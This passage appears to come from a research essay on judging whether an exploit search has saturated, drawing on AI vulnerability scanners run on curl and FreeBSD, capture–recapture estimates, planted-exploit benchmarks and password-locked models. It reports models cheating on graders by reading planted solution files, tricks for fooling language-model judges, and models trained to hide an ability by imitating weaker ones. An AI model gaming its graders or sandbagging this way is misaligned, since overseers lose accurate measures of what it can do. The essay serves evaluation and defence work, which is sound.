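The main objection is that isolating the right function removes the need to search for it, and that search may take most of the effort. The prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also hinted at the arithmetic problem behind it. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave several models the relevant files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and they still mostly failed when told which function to look at.

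The models also raised many false alarms. When Fort gave them the repaired FreeBSD function, they still reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs. Only one model was right every time on both the flawed and repaired versions. A model that reports a flaw in almost everything it reads will score well on a test that contains only flawed code.

Fort accepts that his first test gives an upper bound on how these models would do in an unguided scan, but argues that a good scaffold supplies the missing context by choosing what the model sees. *System Over Model* tests this with a simple scanner that goes through every file. One model call writes a security briefing on the file, a second looks for bugs, and several more try to reject false findings. Given the whole FreeBSD file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17 of 18.

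Fort then scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files with one of the cheapest models available. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's checks. His team reviewed the top 30 to 40 and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All this work, including the benchmarks, cost under $100 in model fees. The new bugs are better evidence than the rediscovery, because Fort already knew what the showcased flaw looked like when he built the scanner, and its prompts are tuned for memory errors of the same general kind. He says the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's main system has found. Neither test required a model to build a working attack, which was the most impressive part of Anthropic's announcement.

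clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, by a researcher who sells a course on such methods, ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small open models. Both missed the known flaw at first. On repeated runs, one model found it 17 times out of 17, and the other's finding survived review 11 times out of 14. A developer who tries a new scaffold once could easily mistake bad luck for a lack of ability.

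Of the 30 findings that survived one of the first two scans, only one was a real defect. clearbluejar added a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each flaw, which cut the list to five. In five separate tests on the known flaw, this filter kept it every time. But judging from clearbluejar's description of the five remaining findings, the filter may have dropped the one real defect. A filter that removes false findings can also remove real exploits, so the developer should check a sample of what each filter rejects.

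The developer with the coding suite could use Fort's approach and show the exploiter each part of the grader in turn. If the exploiter then finds exploits it missed when choosing where to look, it plateaued because of how it searched, not because it couldn't recognise them.

### Testing an old and a new model with both scaffolds

A developer who upgrades the model and scaffold together can't tell which one produced the extra finds. In the example, the main exploiter combines a new model with a new scaffold. The old model is the middle attacker from the ladder test. The developer runs each model with each scaffold 1,000 times.

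| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 9 types | 13 types | 4 |
| New model | 12 types | 18 types | 6 |
| Gain from model | 3 | 5 | |

If the two gains were additive, the new model with the new scaffold would find 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 types. It finds 18, because the scaffold adds six types with the new model and only four with the old one. A developer who measured the scaffold only on the old model would have underestimated its gain on the new model by a third.

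For the same reason, a plateau measured on a weak model may not carry over to a stronger one. A weak model gains nothing from a debugger whose output it can't interpret, or from notes it never reads. The developer's log would then show that engineering had stopped improving results, although a stronger model could have used the same tools. The developer should save rejected changes and try them again with each new model.

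A difference of two types is weak evidence, since repeating the runs could change any of the four counts by one or two. The scaffold also raised the count by about the same proportion for both models, 44% for the old and 50% for the new. Comparing the lists of exploits would reveal more than comparing totals. Even if the new model with the new scaffold found everything the other combinations did, we can only tell from the totals that between zero and five of its 18 types needed both upgrades.

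Starace ran a larger version of this test, with five models and three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. One scaffold was ReAct, another wrote a plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6, contrary to Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less to stronger models. The gap was only 6 points for GPT-5.5, however, so greater ability doesn't always bring a larger gap. On the easier tasks, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, had the largest gap, at 23 points.

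The figures for Opus and Sonnet on the harder tasks leave out runs affected by a software bug. Counting those runs as failures cuts the Opus gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of its lower scores. The results are good evidence that a scaffold's value varies between models, but they don't show how to predict that value for a new model.

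### How much ability remains unelicited

Researchers disagree about how far today's elicitation falls short of the best that current models could do. Elicitation may follow scaling laws, so that performance improves predictably with effort. Returns to better scaffolds would then diminish predictably, and a new scaffold would rarely double the performance of a well-tested model. A developer could measure the trend and estimate what ten times the effort would achieve. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex is consistent with this. Starace's results fit less well, because the same change of scaffold helped some models much more than others. Nobody has enough data to rule out occasional large jumps from new methods.

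An evaluator can also estimate an upper bound from the tasks on which companies train their models most heavily. After a great deal of reinforcement learning on coding, a model probably performs fairly close to its best there. If it does worse on messier tasks, the evaluator can cautiously assume that better elicitation would raise it to its coding level, and use that level as the bound. For an exploiter, this means assuming that it could find exploits as well as it completes programming tasks of similar difficulty. The hard part is deciding which tasks are comparable. The bound also applies only when the model gets no more compute per attempt than it had in training, roughly speaking.

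Other researchers point out that nobody has fully elicited a recent model. Companies replace their flagship models within months, so there is little reason to spend years learning to use one well. Thousands of researchers spent years on BERT, a language model from 2018. Without similar work on a current model, it is hard to refute the claim that the model could do far more than it has so far. This is a good reason not to treat current results as a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the model's true limit is much higher.

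A developer deciding whether to train on a suite doesn't need to know whether better scaffolding would find more exploits, because that decision depends only on what the target optimizer could find. The question matters much more if the developer plans to release the model's weights.

The developer can still test its estimate of the gap. In the effort log above, returns had fallen to about one new type per doubling, so another 120 hours should find about one more. A second team could spend those hours on the same model without seeing the first team's scaffold. If the forecast were right and new finds were rare, independent events, the second team would find five or more new types less than 1% of the time. If it did find five, the plateau most likely came from the first team's ideas rather than from the model or the suite.

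## What it means when different methods agree

A second method with different weaknesses might find exploits that the first exploiter can't. If it mostly finds exploits the first one already found, that is evidence that few are left, unless the two methods share a reason for missing the rest.

The developer with the coding suite runs a second exploiter, built on another company's model, which reads the grader's source code before it attempts any task. This exploiter finds 15 exploit types. The main exploiter had already found 18, including 12 of these 15, so the developer now knows of 18 + 15 − 12 = 21 types.

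### The same exploits, the same number, or nothing new

Agreement between two methods is most useful when they find the same exploits. The main exploiter had already found 12 of the 15 exploit types the second one found, or 80%. If those 15 are a fair sample of all the exploit types in the suite, the main exploiter has found about 80% of the total.

The fact that two methods find the same number of exploits is almost no evidence of saturation. If two exploiters each find 18 types and share 17, there may be few left to find, but if they share only 3, the suite probably contains many more. Equal totals can also come from equal budgets, or from an auditor who recognises only a limited number of kinds of cheating.

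When several methods find nothing further, that is stronger evidence that no exploits remain if each method was likely to find one. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that exploits remain, and runs three new searches that would each have a 30% chance of finding one if they do. If the searches are independent, all three would still miss the remaining exploits 34% of the time, so three empty results would lower the chance that exploits remain from 50% to about 26%. If the searches share all their weaknesses, so that they succeed or fail together, three empty results are only as informative as one, and the chance falls only to 41%.

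### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch carry marks. The same calculation, called capture–recapture, works for exploits. Let N be the total number of exploit types, a and b the numbers that two methods find, and m the number they have in common. If the second method is no more likely to find an exploit because the first one found it, it should find the same share of the first method's a types as of all N:

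m / a = b / N, so N = a·b / m

In the example, N is 18 × 15 / 12, or about 22. The developer already knows of 21, so this leaves one or two unfound. The usual approximate 95% interval, with a correction for small samples, runs from the 21 already known to about 25.

The estimate depends heavily on how exploits are matched between the two lists. If two of the 12 matches turn out to need separate repairs, m falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 27, with 23 types known. The developer should apply the one-repair rule to the matches too, by replaying each exploit in a pair against the other's repair.

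The interval covers only sampling error and assumes that the finds are independent. In practice they rarely are, even if the two exploiters never see each other's results, because some exploits are easy for both. Let p_i be the chance that the first method finds exploit i and q_i the chance that the second does. The expected overlap is the sum of p_i·q_i, which equals N times the product of the average chances plus N times their covariance. Substituting this into the formula gives

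estimate ≈ N / [1 + cov(p, q) / (p̄·q̄)]

where p̄ and q̄ are the averages. If both methods favour the same exploits, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. If each is good where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

The developer's numbers could easily come from a suite with 30 exploit types, 15 easy and 15 hard:

| | Exist | Main exploiter finds | Second exploiter finds | Expected in common |
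|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 | 14 | 12 | 11.2 |
| Hard | 15 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| All | 30 | 18 | 15 | 12 |

Within each row the two exploiters are independent, and the totals match the example exactly. But nine types are still unfound, rather than one or two, and nearly all of them are hard. The Chao1 estimate from the main exploiter's log was also 22, but this is weak confirmation because Chao1 comes out low for the same reason.

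Complementary methods cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Suppose a suite has 20 exploit types, 10 that use leaked files and 10 that use weak tests. One method finds 9 of the leaks and 3 of the weak tests, and the other finds 3 and 9. They would share about 5.4 types, and the formula would give 27. This error is less dangerous, since it makes the developer search longer than necessary. Complementary methods also find more types between them, so the developer shouldn't choose similar methods to get a smaller estimate.

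Like repeat counts, an overlap estimate doesn't cover exploits that neither method can reach.

### How often independent searchers find the same flaw

Software security has some data on how often separate searchers find the same thing. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how many had come from more than one independent party. The share was 12.7% overall and ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Andy Ozment's earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins found just under 8%.

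If two equally productive searchers shared 12.7% of their finds, the formula would put the total at about eight times what either had found. But these rates come from many people who each looked at a small part of a large program, not from two complete searches. They also leave out some overlap, because once a company repairs a reported flaw, nobody can find it in the new version. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

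Herr and colleagues also had to correct their first version because some of its duplicates came from Google's automated testing and others were repeat reports from one person. A developer comparing exploiters has the same problem if one of them had access to the other's notes.

A RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart found that about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) lasted an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure, according to a RAND press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of conference slides by Ablon, Herr and colleagues, gives two possible explanations for long lives and low rates of rediscovery. Either vulnerabilities are dense, so that searchers keep finding different ones, or they are hard to find. Either explanation would weaken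 a claim of saturation. If exploits are dense, many remain, and if they are hard to find, a stronger optimizer may find what both searchers missed.

Independence can also fail because searchers react to the same events. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other. AI tools may strengthen this effect. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer software curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that when the project publishes new vulnerabilities and fixes, an "army of AI-using researchers" gives them to models to look for similar mistakes. He also warns people who report flaws that the team may have already seen theirs seven times. His complaint is anecdotal, but it suggests that AI-assisted searchers often find the same flaws.

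If the developer repairs the suite between searches, the searches won't overlap. The developer can instead compare the number of exploit types found in successive searches of equal effort. If each search finds the same share of the types that remain, and the first finds n1 types and the second n2, the estimated total is n1² / (n1 − n2). For example, finding 18 types and then 6 gives a total of 27. This estimate is usually too low as well, because the first search removes the easiest exploits and leaves harder ones for the second. The method gives no estimate if the second search finds at least as many types as the first.

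### Three empty lists for curl

curl is a good test of agreement between methods, because several AI tools searched the same code in 2026 and its maintainers judged the results. It consists of about 176,000 lines of C and has more than 20 billion installations. It had already been through years of fuzzing, static analysis and paid audits when the project began using AI scanners. Three of these, AISLE's system, OpenAI's Codex Security and a product called ZeroPath, led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, according to Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Probably a dozen or more of their finds received a CVE, a public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability. So the older methods had left a great deal unfound in one of the most heavily tested programs in the world.

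In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos ran it on curl and sent Stenberg the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl already documents and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools. He also expected more problems to be found, and hoped to keep scanning with Mythos and other AIs "until they truly stop finding new problems".

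The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One had been in the code since 2001. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to give its maintainers a rest, and began accepting them again on 3 August.

By 24 August, the tools seemed to have stopped finding anything new in curl. Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. ZeroPath had nothing further either. Fort (2026) quotes these posts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. AISLE then ran its own system on curl, and by the next day Stenberg had counted 29 reports from it.

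| Date in 2026 | Search | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed by curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos | 5 | 1 low |
| By 24 August | Mythos, Codex Security, ZeroPath | none further | none |
| From 24 August | AISLE | 29 | 6 low, within days |
| 15 September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner, one report | 1 | 1 high |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner, full batch | 45 | 5 low |

The OSS Scanner service searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that of the 45 it reported in November, curl rated 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. Another report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

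AISLE sells its system, and Fort presents the August result as a win over OpenAI and Anthropic by six to zero. The facts don't depend on his word, because curl's maintainers decided which reports deserved a CVE, and their announcement of 2 September, archived by Openwall (2026), includes all six. His explanation, that a specialised system beats a frontier model, is harder to accept. His post gives no budget for any of the tools, so AISLE may have searched harder. AISLE had also been scanning curl for about a year, with what Stenberg calls a team of skilled humans behind it, and its earlier scans presumably missed most of these flaws too.

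curl also changes quickly, at about 11 commits a day, so a late find might be in code that the earlier tools never saw. This explanation fails for at least five of AISLE's six. One entered the code in version 8.14.0, according to curl's *CVE-2026-80229* (2026). Debian's *CVE-2026-80230*, Debian's *CVE-2026-80231* and Debian's *CVE-2026-80255*, from the security tracker of a Linux distribution, trace three more to versions 7.45.0, 7.71.0 and 8.13.0. curl's own records trace a fifth to 7.46.0. All five were therefore present when Mythos ran in May, shortly before version 8.21.0.

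In October, curl published at least eight more low-severity vulnerabilities that had entered the code between versions 7.10.8 and 8.7.0. An AISLE researcher reported at least six of them, and Anthropic reported one. So when all three lists were empty, the code contained at least 13 vulnerabilities that curl later confirmed, including the five from August. Some of the five confirmed flaws found in November may have been new, because curl had probably merged about 800 commits since August.

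Mythos's May report also shows that a claim of coverage is weak evidence that no bugs remain. The report claimed to have covered connection reuse, all versions of HTTP and nearly every other part of curl, and it listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but curl had at least four. One, curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. It affected versions 7.88.0 to 8.20.0, and curl fixed it in June. AISLE's August finds included another use-after-free, and the October list has a third, along with a bug that made curl read past the end of a buffer. The tool may well have read all the relevant files without recognizing these bugs.

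The number of confirmed finds also depends on curl's standards. Stenberg says the project has gradually raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability and now more often rejects flaws that need an absurd combination of options. Curl confirmed only 11% of the November batch, against about 21% of AISLE's 29 reports in August. Some of this difference probably comes from the higher bar, so the two percentages are weak evidence about which tool is better.

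Although most of the late finds were minor, a developer would have been unwise to treat the three empty lists as a limit on how serious the remaining flaws could be. In September, OSS Scanner reported a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, and he shortened the release cycle by two weeks to fix it. Curl rated it high rather than critical because an attack would need many specific conditions and would most likely just crash the program. Stenberg doesn't say when the mistake was introduced, so it may have entered the code after the August scans.

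The empty lists were good evidence that running those three tools again in the same way would find little, but poor evidence that curl had few flaws left. A fourth tool found confirmed flaws within a day or so, and Anthropic's own later service found more. Nobody can estimate the number remaining from the overlap between the tools' findings, because curl fixed the flaws each tool found before the next one ran. Comparing successive rounds doesn't work either, because the confirmed counts don't fall steadily and the searches differed too much in effort.

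### Choosing methods that fail for different reasons

The easiest way to vary the second method is to use a model from another company, but that may not be enough. In Fort's and Semgrep's tests on the FreeBSD flaw, the set-up affected the result more than the choice of model. Two exploiters with different models but the same prompt, tools and files could therefore both fail for the same reason.

A different search procedure probably adds more. Stenberg says AI analyzers, unlike his older tools, can detect when a comment and the code disagree, check code for platforms the project can't run its analyzers on, and use knowledge of how other libraries and internet protocols are supposed to behave. At least four of AISLE's August finds involved a particular encryption library, operating system or optional component, so fuzzing a standard build would have had little chance of catching them. For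 the coding suite, one exploiter could attempt the tasks while another reads the grader for gaps between the written requirements and the tests. A conventional fuzzer could send malformed submissions to the grader and look for crashes that count as passes.

Training data can also give two methods the same blind spot. If the developer fine-tunes both exploiters on the same list of old exploits, both will probably look for similar ones. It would be better to train only one of them on the list. Tests on deliberately locked models show that two fine-tuning methods can give different results on the same model, so the developer shouldn't rely on a single method.

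Exploiters with different access to the grader may also find different exploits. One that sees the grader's source code may find logical errors that would take thousands of attempts to hit using scores alone, while one without the source may discover odd behaviour that the code seems to rule out. If the grader is a reward model, access to its internal activations gives a third way to find exploits. The developer should record these differences in access, because an exploit that one method cannot reach will reduce the overlap between methods and raise the capture–recapture estimate.

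Human experts are likely to differ from any model in some useful ways, particularly in judging what the designer meant. Stenberg says that AI tools find new instances of familiar errors and that none had reported an entirely new kind of vulnerability. People might not find new kinds of exploit in a coding suite either, but a few days of an experienced engineer's time would test whether the exploiters all rely on the same familiar tricks.

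Even when the exploiters differ, the same auditor may judge them all, so its blind spots can affect all of their results. The developer should have someone else review a sample of high-scoring attempts that the auditor accepted as honest.

A developer can use a third search to check whether the methods are as independent as they look. The developer hides the first two lists from the third exploiter and runs it on the original, unrepaired suite. If all exploits were equally easy to find and the searches were independent, the third exploiter would find about the same share of the 12 types found by both earlier exploiters as of the 9 found by only one. Suppose it finds 9 of the 12 (75%) and 4 of the 9 (44%), plus 2 new types. The gap between the two shares suggests that all three searches tend to find the same easy exploits. The 2 new types also matter, because the overlap estimate had allowed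 for only one or two unfound types in the whole suite. We would expect these results from the suite with 30 types, in which seven would still be missing.

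## Testing the exploiter where the answer is known

Testers can use repeat counts and overlaps to estimate what a search missed based on what it found. A more direct test is to run the exploiter on a target whose exploits the tester already knows and measure its recall, the share of those exploits it finds. The tester can know the exploits in advance by planting them, choosing a target small enough to solve exactly, or hiding an ability inside a model.

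### Planted exploits

The developer with the coding suite copies it and asks a colleague to plant 20 exploit types in the copy. The main exploiter finds 14 of them, a recall of 70% with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. If natural exploits are as easy to find as planted ones, the 18 natural types it found earlier are also about 70% of the total, which is then 18 / 0.7, or about 26. The interval for recall gives a range of 21 to 37 for that total. The developer's three searches have already found 23 types, so a total of 26 would leave about three to find.

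The natural count should come from the original suite, because planted exploits could hide natural ones. The colleague should write a working attack for each planted exploit, since one that doesn't work would count as a miss. Each planted exploit also needs its own repair, or the one-repair rule would merge it with another.

Planted exploits are easy to score. Deng and colleagues rewarded code that passed either a full set of tests or a weaker check, so code that passed only the weaker check must have exploited it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted four types of exploit in text-based games: a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file that reveals the opponent's instructions, and a file that changes them. The software flags each exploit when an agent uses it, so nobody has to judge the transcript.

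Results on one type of exploit did little to predict results on another. Of the 12 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to use the bug (8%) and the most likely to tamper with the opponent's instructions (31.4%). If every planted exploit is a leaked file, the test would therefore measure recall only for leaked files.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the same approach to 89 coding and terminal tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder the agent could open, and used file watchers to record every read or write. They call the method "sound but not complete" because every flag is a real access, but the method doesn't count exploits that nobody planted.

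Like Thaman's benchmark, both of these measure willingness to cheat rather than recall. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of the coding tasks. When the prompt told it not to access solutions or tests, it never opened them. A model that can complete these tasks can list a folder, so 34.5% would badly understate its recall. A recall test should tell the exploiter to cheat and include exploits that are harder to find than a labelled folder.

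The colleague who plants the exploits shouldn't help tune the exploiter, and the people who tune it should see only the total score. Otherwise they may tune it specifically to the six types of exploit it missed. A second set of planted exploits, kept back until the end, would reveal this. The exploiter may also recognise planted exploits by a newer file date, a different coding style or a folder that no other task has. Harmless edits elsewhere in the suite make the planted exploits harder to recognise.

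Previously reported exploits can also serve as an answer key. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) has one model repeatedly attack a benchmark while another repairs the flaws it finds, then tests the repaired benchmarks against known exploits. On KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics processors, the attack success rate fell from 62% to 0% on a held-out set. On Terminal Bench it fell only from 50% to 39%, so most of the known exploits that had worked before the repairs still worked.

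These exploits are natural, so one objection to planted exploits doesn't apply. But somebody has already found them, so they may be easier to find than the ones that remain, and they may appear in the exploiter's training data. The result also depends on the repairs, because a broad repair can block exploits that the attacking model never found.

### Why planted exploits may be easier to find

A colleague can plant only the exploits they can think of, and an exploiter is likely to think of many of the same ones. Natural exploits arise by accident, and some depend on an interaction between several parts of the grader that nobody would think to design. Others, such as a test that checks only the format of an answer, are easier to find than any planted exploit.

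The suite with 15 easy and 15 hard natural types, of which the main exploiter found 14 and 4, shows how much this matters. If the colleague plants 13 easy exploits and 7 hard ones, and the exploiter does equally well on them, it should find about 12 and 2:

| | Planted | Found | Recall | Natural types found | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 12 | 92% | 14 | 15 |
| Hard | 7 | 2 | 29% | 4 | 14 |
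| Both, estimated together | 20 | 14 | 70% | 18 | 26 |

The pooled estimate of 26 is too low because the plants are easier on average than the natural exploits. Estimating the two groups separately gives 29, close to the true total. But finding 2 of the 7 hard plants is compatible with a recall from 8% to 64%, so there could be between 6 and 49 hard types. The developer would learn more by planting mostly hard exploits. If some natural exploits are harder still and the exploiter finds none of them, neither estimate will include them.

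The developer can separate easy exploits from hard ones by running the two weaker attackers from the ladder test on both the planted exploits and the naturally occurring ones, and recording how often each attacker finds each exploit.

Difficulty also has more than one component. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied which known way of fooling language-model judges a small model would come to exploit during training. The answer depended on both how often the judge accepted a trick and how readily the model tried it. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the winning trick ranked first on neither measure. A good set of plants would therefore include both obvious tricks that usually fail and obscure ones that always work.

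### Planted weaknesses in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers gives the clearest evidence that planting can expose a false plateau. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Researchers proposed hundreds of defences against such images, usually citing their own failed attacks as evidence that the defences worked. Stronger attacks later broke most of the defences.

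Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed testing the attack first:

1. They keep the defended classifier's inner layers and remove only the last one.
2. For one image, they generate many altered copies. Some are well within the permitted amount of change and others are exactly at the limit.
3. They train a new last layer to put these two groups in different classes, and skip the image if it can't separate them perfectly.
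4. They run the original attack on the new classifier.

Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example for the original image, so an attack that finds none is too weak.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences. Stronger attacks had already broken 11 of the defences, and the team broke the other two itself. Eleven of the 13 evaluations scored below the pass mark of 95%. In the worst case they describe, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time because the evaluation code had left part of the network changing during the attack. Once this was fixed and the attack was given more search steps, it found a planted example every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to 1% or less.

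Two flawed evaluations still passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but it tried to change the classifier's answer even when that answer was wrong, so it sometimes corrected mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because its new classifier always starts with the right answer. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random changes found them more than 75% of the time.

The opposite error also occurred with four of the improved attacks, which failed the test even though they broke the defences they were aimed at. A poor score therefore doesn't invalidate the exploits an exploiter has found, but suggests that a better exploiter could find more.

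A recall test needs a baseline, such as the random attack. If a simple script or the weakest attacker on the ladder finds 12 of the 20 planted types, finding 14 with the main exploiter is not very impressive. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random search does nearly as well at that point, or if no version is easy enough for the attack to succeed that often, the attack has failed the test.

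### Games with an exact answer

In some games, a computer can calculate the best response to a fixed opponent strategy, which is the best possible way to exploit it. The program works backwards from every possible ending and picks the most profitable action at each point. Comparing an approximate exploiter's winnings with those of the best response shows how much of the available value the exploiter captured. This is similar to recall, but it measures value instead of counting items.

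Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, were the first to calculate best responses to serious programs in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and almost 10^18 game states. They cut the work to about a day on 72 processors by not repeating calculations for situations that look the same to the opponent.

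Poker researchers measure winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets. Seven programs from a 2010 competition lost between 0.135 and 0.422 big blinds per game to their best responses. These weaknesses were not visible in their match results. The top-ranked program beat two versions of its rival Hyperborean by only 0.003 and 0.001 big blinds per game, but it lost more than twice as much to its best response as either of them did. A target may lose heavily to an opponent designed to exploit it even if several strong opponents fail to beat it by much.

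No-limit hold'em allows many more bet sizes, which makes it far too large for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used an approximation they call local best response. It works out which cards the opponent probably holds, looks one action ahead, and assumes that nobody will bet again. Because it plays by the rules, its average winnings are a lower bound on what the true best response would win.

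Local best response was also tested against a player who always calls, where the best possible response is known to win about 50 big blinds per hand. It won 34 when it could bet in every round and 49 when it could bet only in the last two. When allowed to bet earlier, it bet everything as soon as it had better than even odds, before later cards could give it more information. Giving an exploiter more options can therefore reduce its winnings, and in this case restricting it recovered almost all the missing value.

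Local best response did much worse against a program that used full information about its cards but only a few bet sizes. Limited to those bet sizes, the best response won 0.09 big blinds per hand, while local best response lost 0.54. With 56 betting options in the last two rounds, local best response won 2.4. Someone who tested only the limited bet sizes might have concluded that the program was nearly impossible to exploit.

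An exploiter can also learn by reinforcement, as in Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*. In two very small games, their learned exploiter reached between 86% and 99.6% of the best response's value. They then compared it with local best response against three simple strategies in a larger poker game:

| Opponent's strategy | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
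|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Timbers and colleagues describe this game as both limit and no-limit. The exact value for the player who always calls matches Johanson's for limit hold'em, so the game was almost certainly limit.

Each method missed about a third of the value against one opponent and almost none against the others. Local best response assumes that the opponent will keep calling, which is exactly right for one of the three opponents. It doesn't plan several steps ahead, which exploiting random play requires. An exploiter's recall on one target is therefore a poor predictor of its recall on another, even in the same game.

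The same learned exploiter also stopped improving in chess. It beat an early version of a chess program but none of the versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against these later versions by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The program couldn't beat the higher levels of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, so it presumably had weaknesses to exploit.

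Being good at a game can't replace searching for exploits. In one of the small games, a nearly perfect player won only about 30% of what a best response would have won against a weak opponent, because a perfect player guards against losses and doesn't look for the opponent's mistakes.

A developer could likewise build a tiny grader. If a submission consists of four steps chosen from 20 possible actions, there are 160,000 submissions, and a script can try them all. But the exploiter may behave differently on a real grader, where it has to choose from a nearly unlimited number of things to try. Johanson and colleagues found a similar problem in poker when they trained programs on simplified versions of hold'em. With longer training, the programs kept getting harder to exploit in the simplified game, but after some early gains they became slightly easier to exploit in the full one.

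### Models with a hidden ability

A third test checks only elicitation, including the fine-tuning used in what Clymer calls generalization-bounding elicitation. The tester hides one of a model's abilities, and a second team tries to recover it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual way to do this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The model's score with the password shows what it can do, and a team then tries to recover that ability without the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

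Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy worked examples, often recovered most of the hidden performance from a single good example on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers left performance well short of the hidden level, however many answers the team used.

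Other researchers later used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activations, to make the abilities harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, they could still recover the ability by showing the model solved examples or by writing the start of its answer. Activation steering, which changes the activations as the model runs, didn't work. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability, even when it just taught the model not to refuse. Combining methods generally helped. A developer who tested only prompting, and only on multiple-choice questions, would have overestimated how well prompting works on code.

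The developer with the coding suite could password-lock its own exploiter, so that it would find 18 exploit types when given the password and otherwise imitate the weakest attacker on the ladder, which found 8. If a team without the password can get the exploiter back to about 18, the team's elicitation methods are good enough for this kind of hidden ability.

Natural abilities may be harder to draw out than locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models specifically on the hidden tasks, which may have made the ability unusually easy to draw out. In a toy setting, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. The test also covers only what a prompt could have drawn out, not what the model could do with a better scaffold or new training.

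### When two kinds of fine-tuning disagree

Greenblatt and colleagues found reinforcement learning less reliable than supervised fine-tuning at recovering hidden abilities. They used it where they had no good examples but could recognise a good answer. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem.

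One of their methods generated 640 answers per round and trained the model on the best 64. If one answer in 10,000 is correct, a round has only about a 6% chance of containing a correct answer. Even when it does, the other 63 answers in the training batch are probably wrong. The score stays flat, as it would if the model lacked the ability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning could level off below a model's known ability, and that supervised fine-tuning recovered that ability.

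A developer can use this disagreement to test an exploiter that has levelled off under reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning a copy on a few worked exploits and running it again. If the copy finds new types of exploit that were not among the examples, the plateau was false. Finding nothing new is weaker evidence of saturation, because the examples may have been too different or too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, but examples from a subject outside the locked set helped little. The worked exploits should therefore come from tasks similar to those in the suite.

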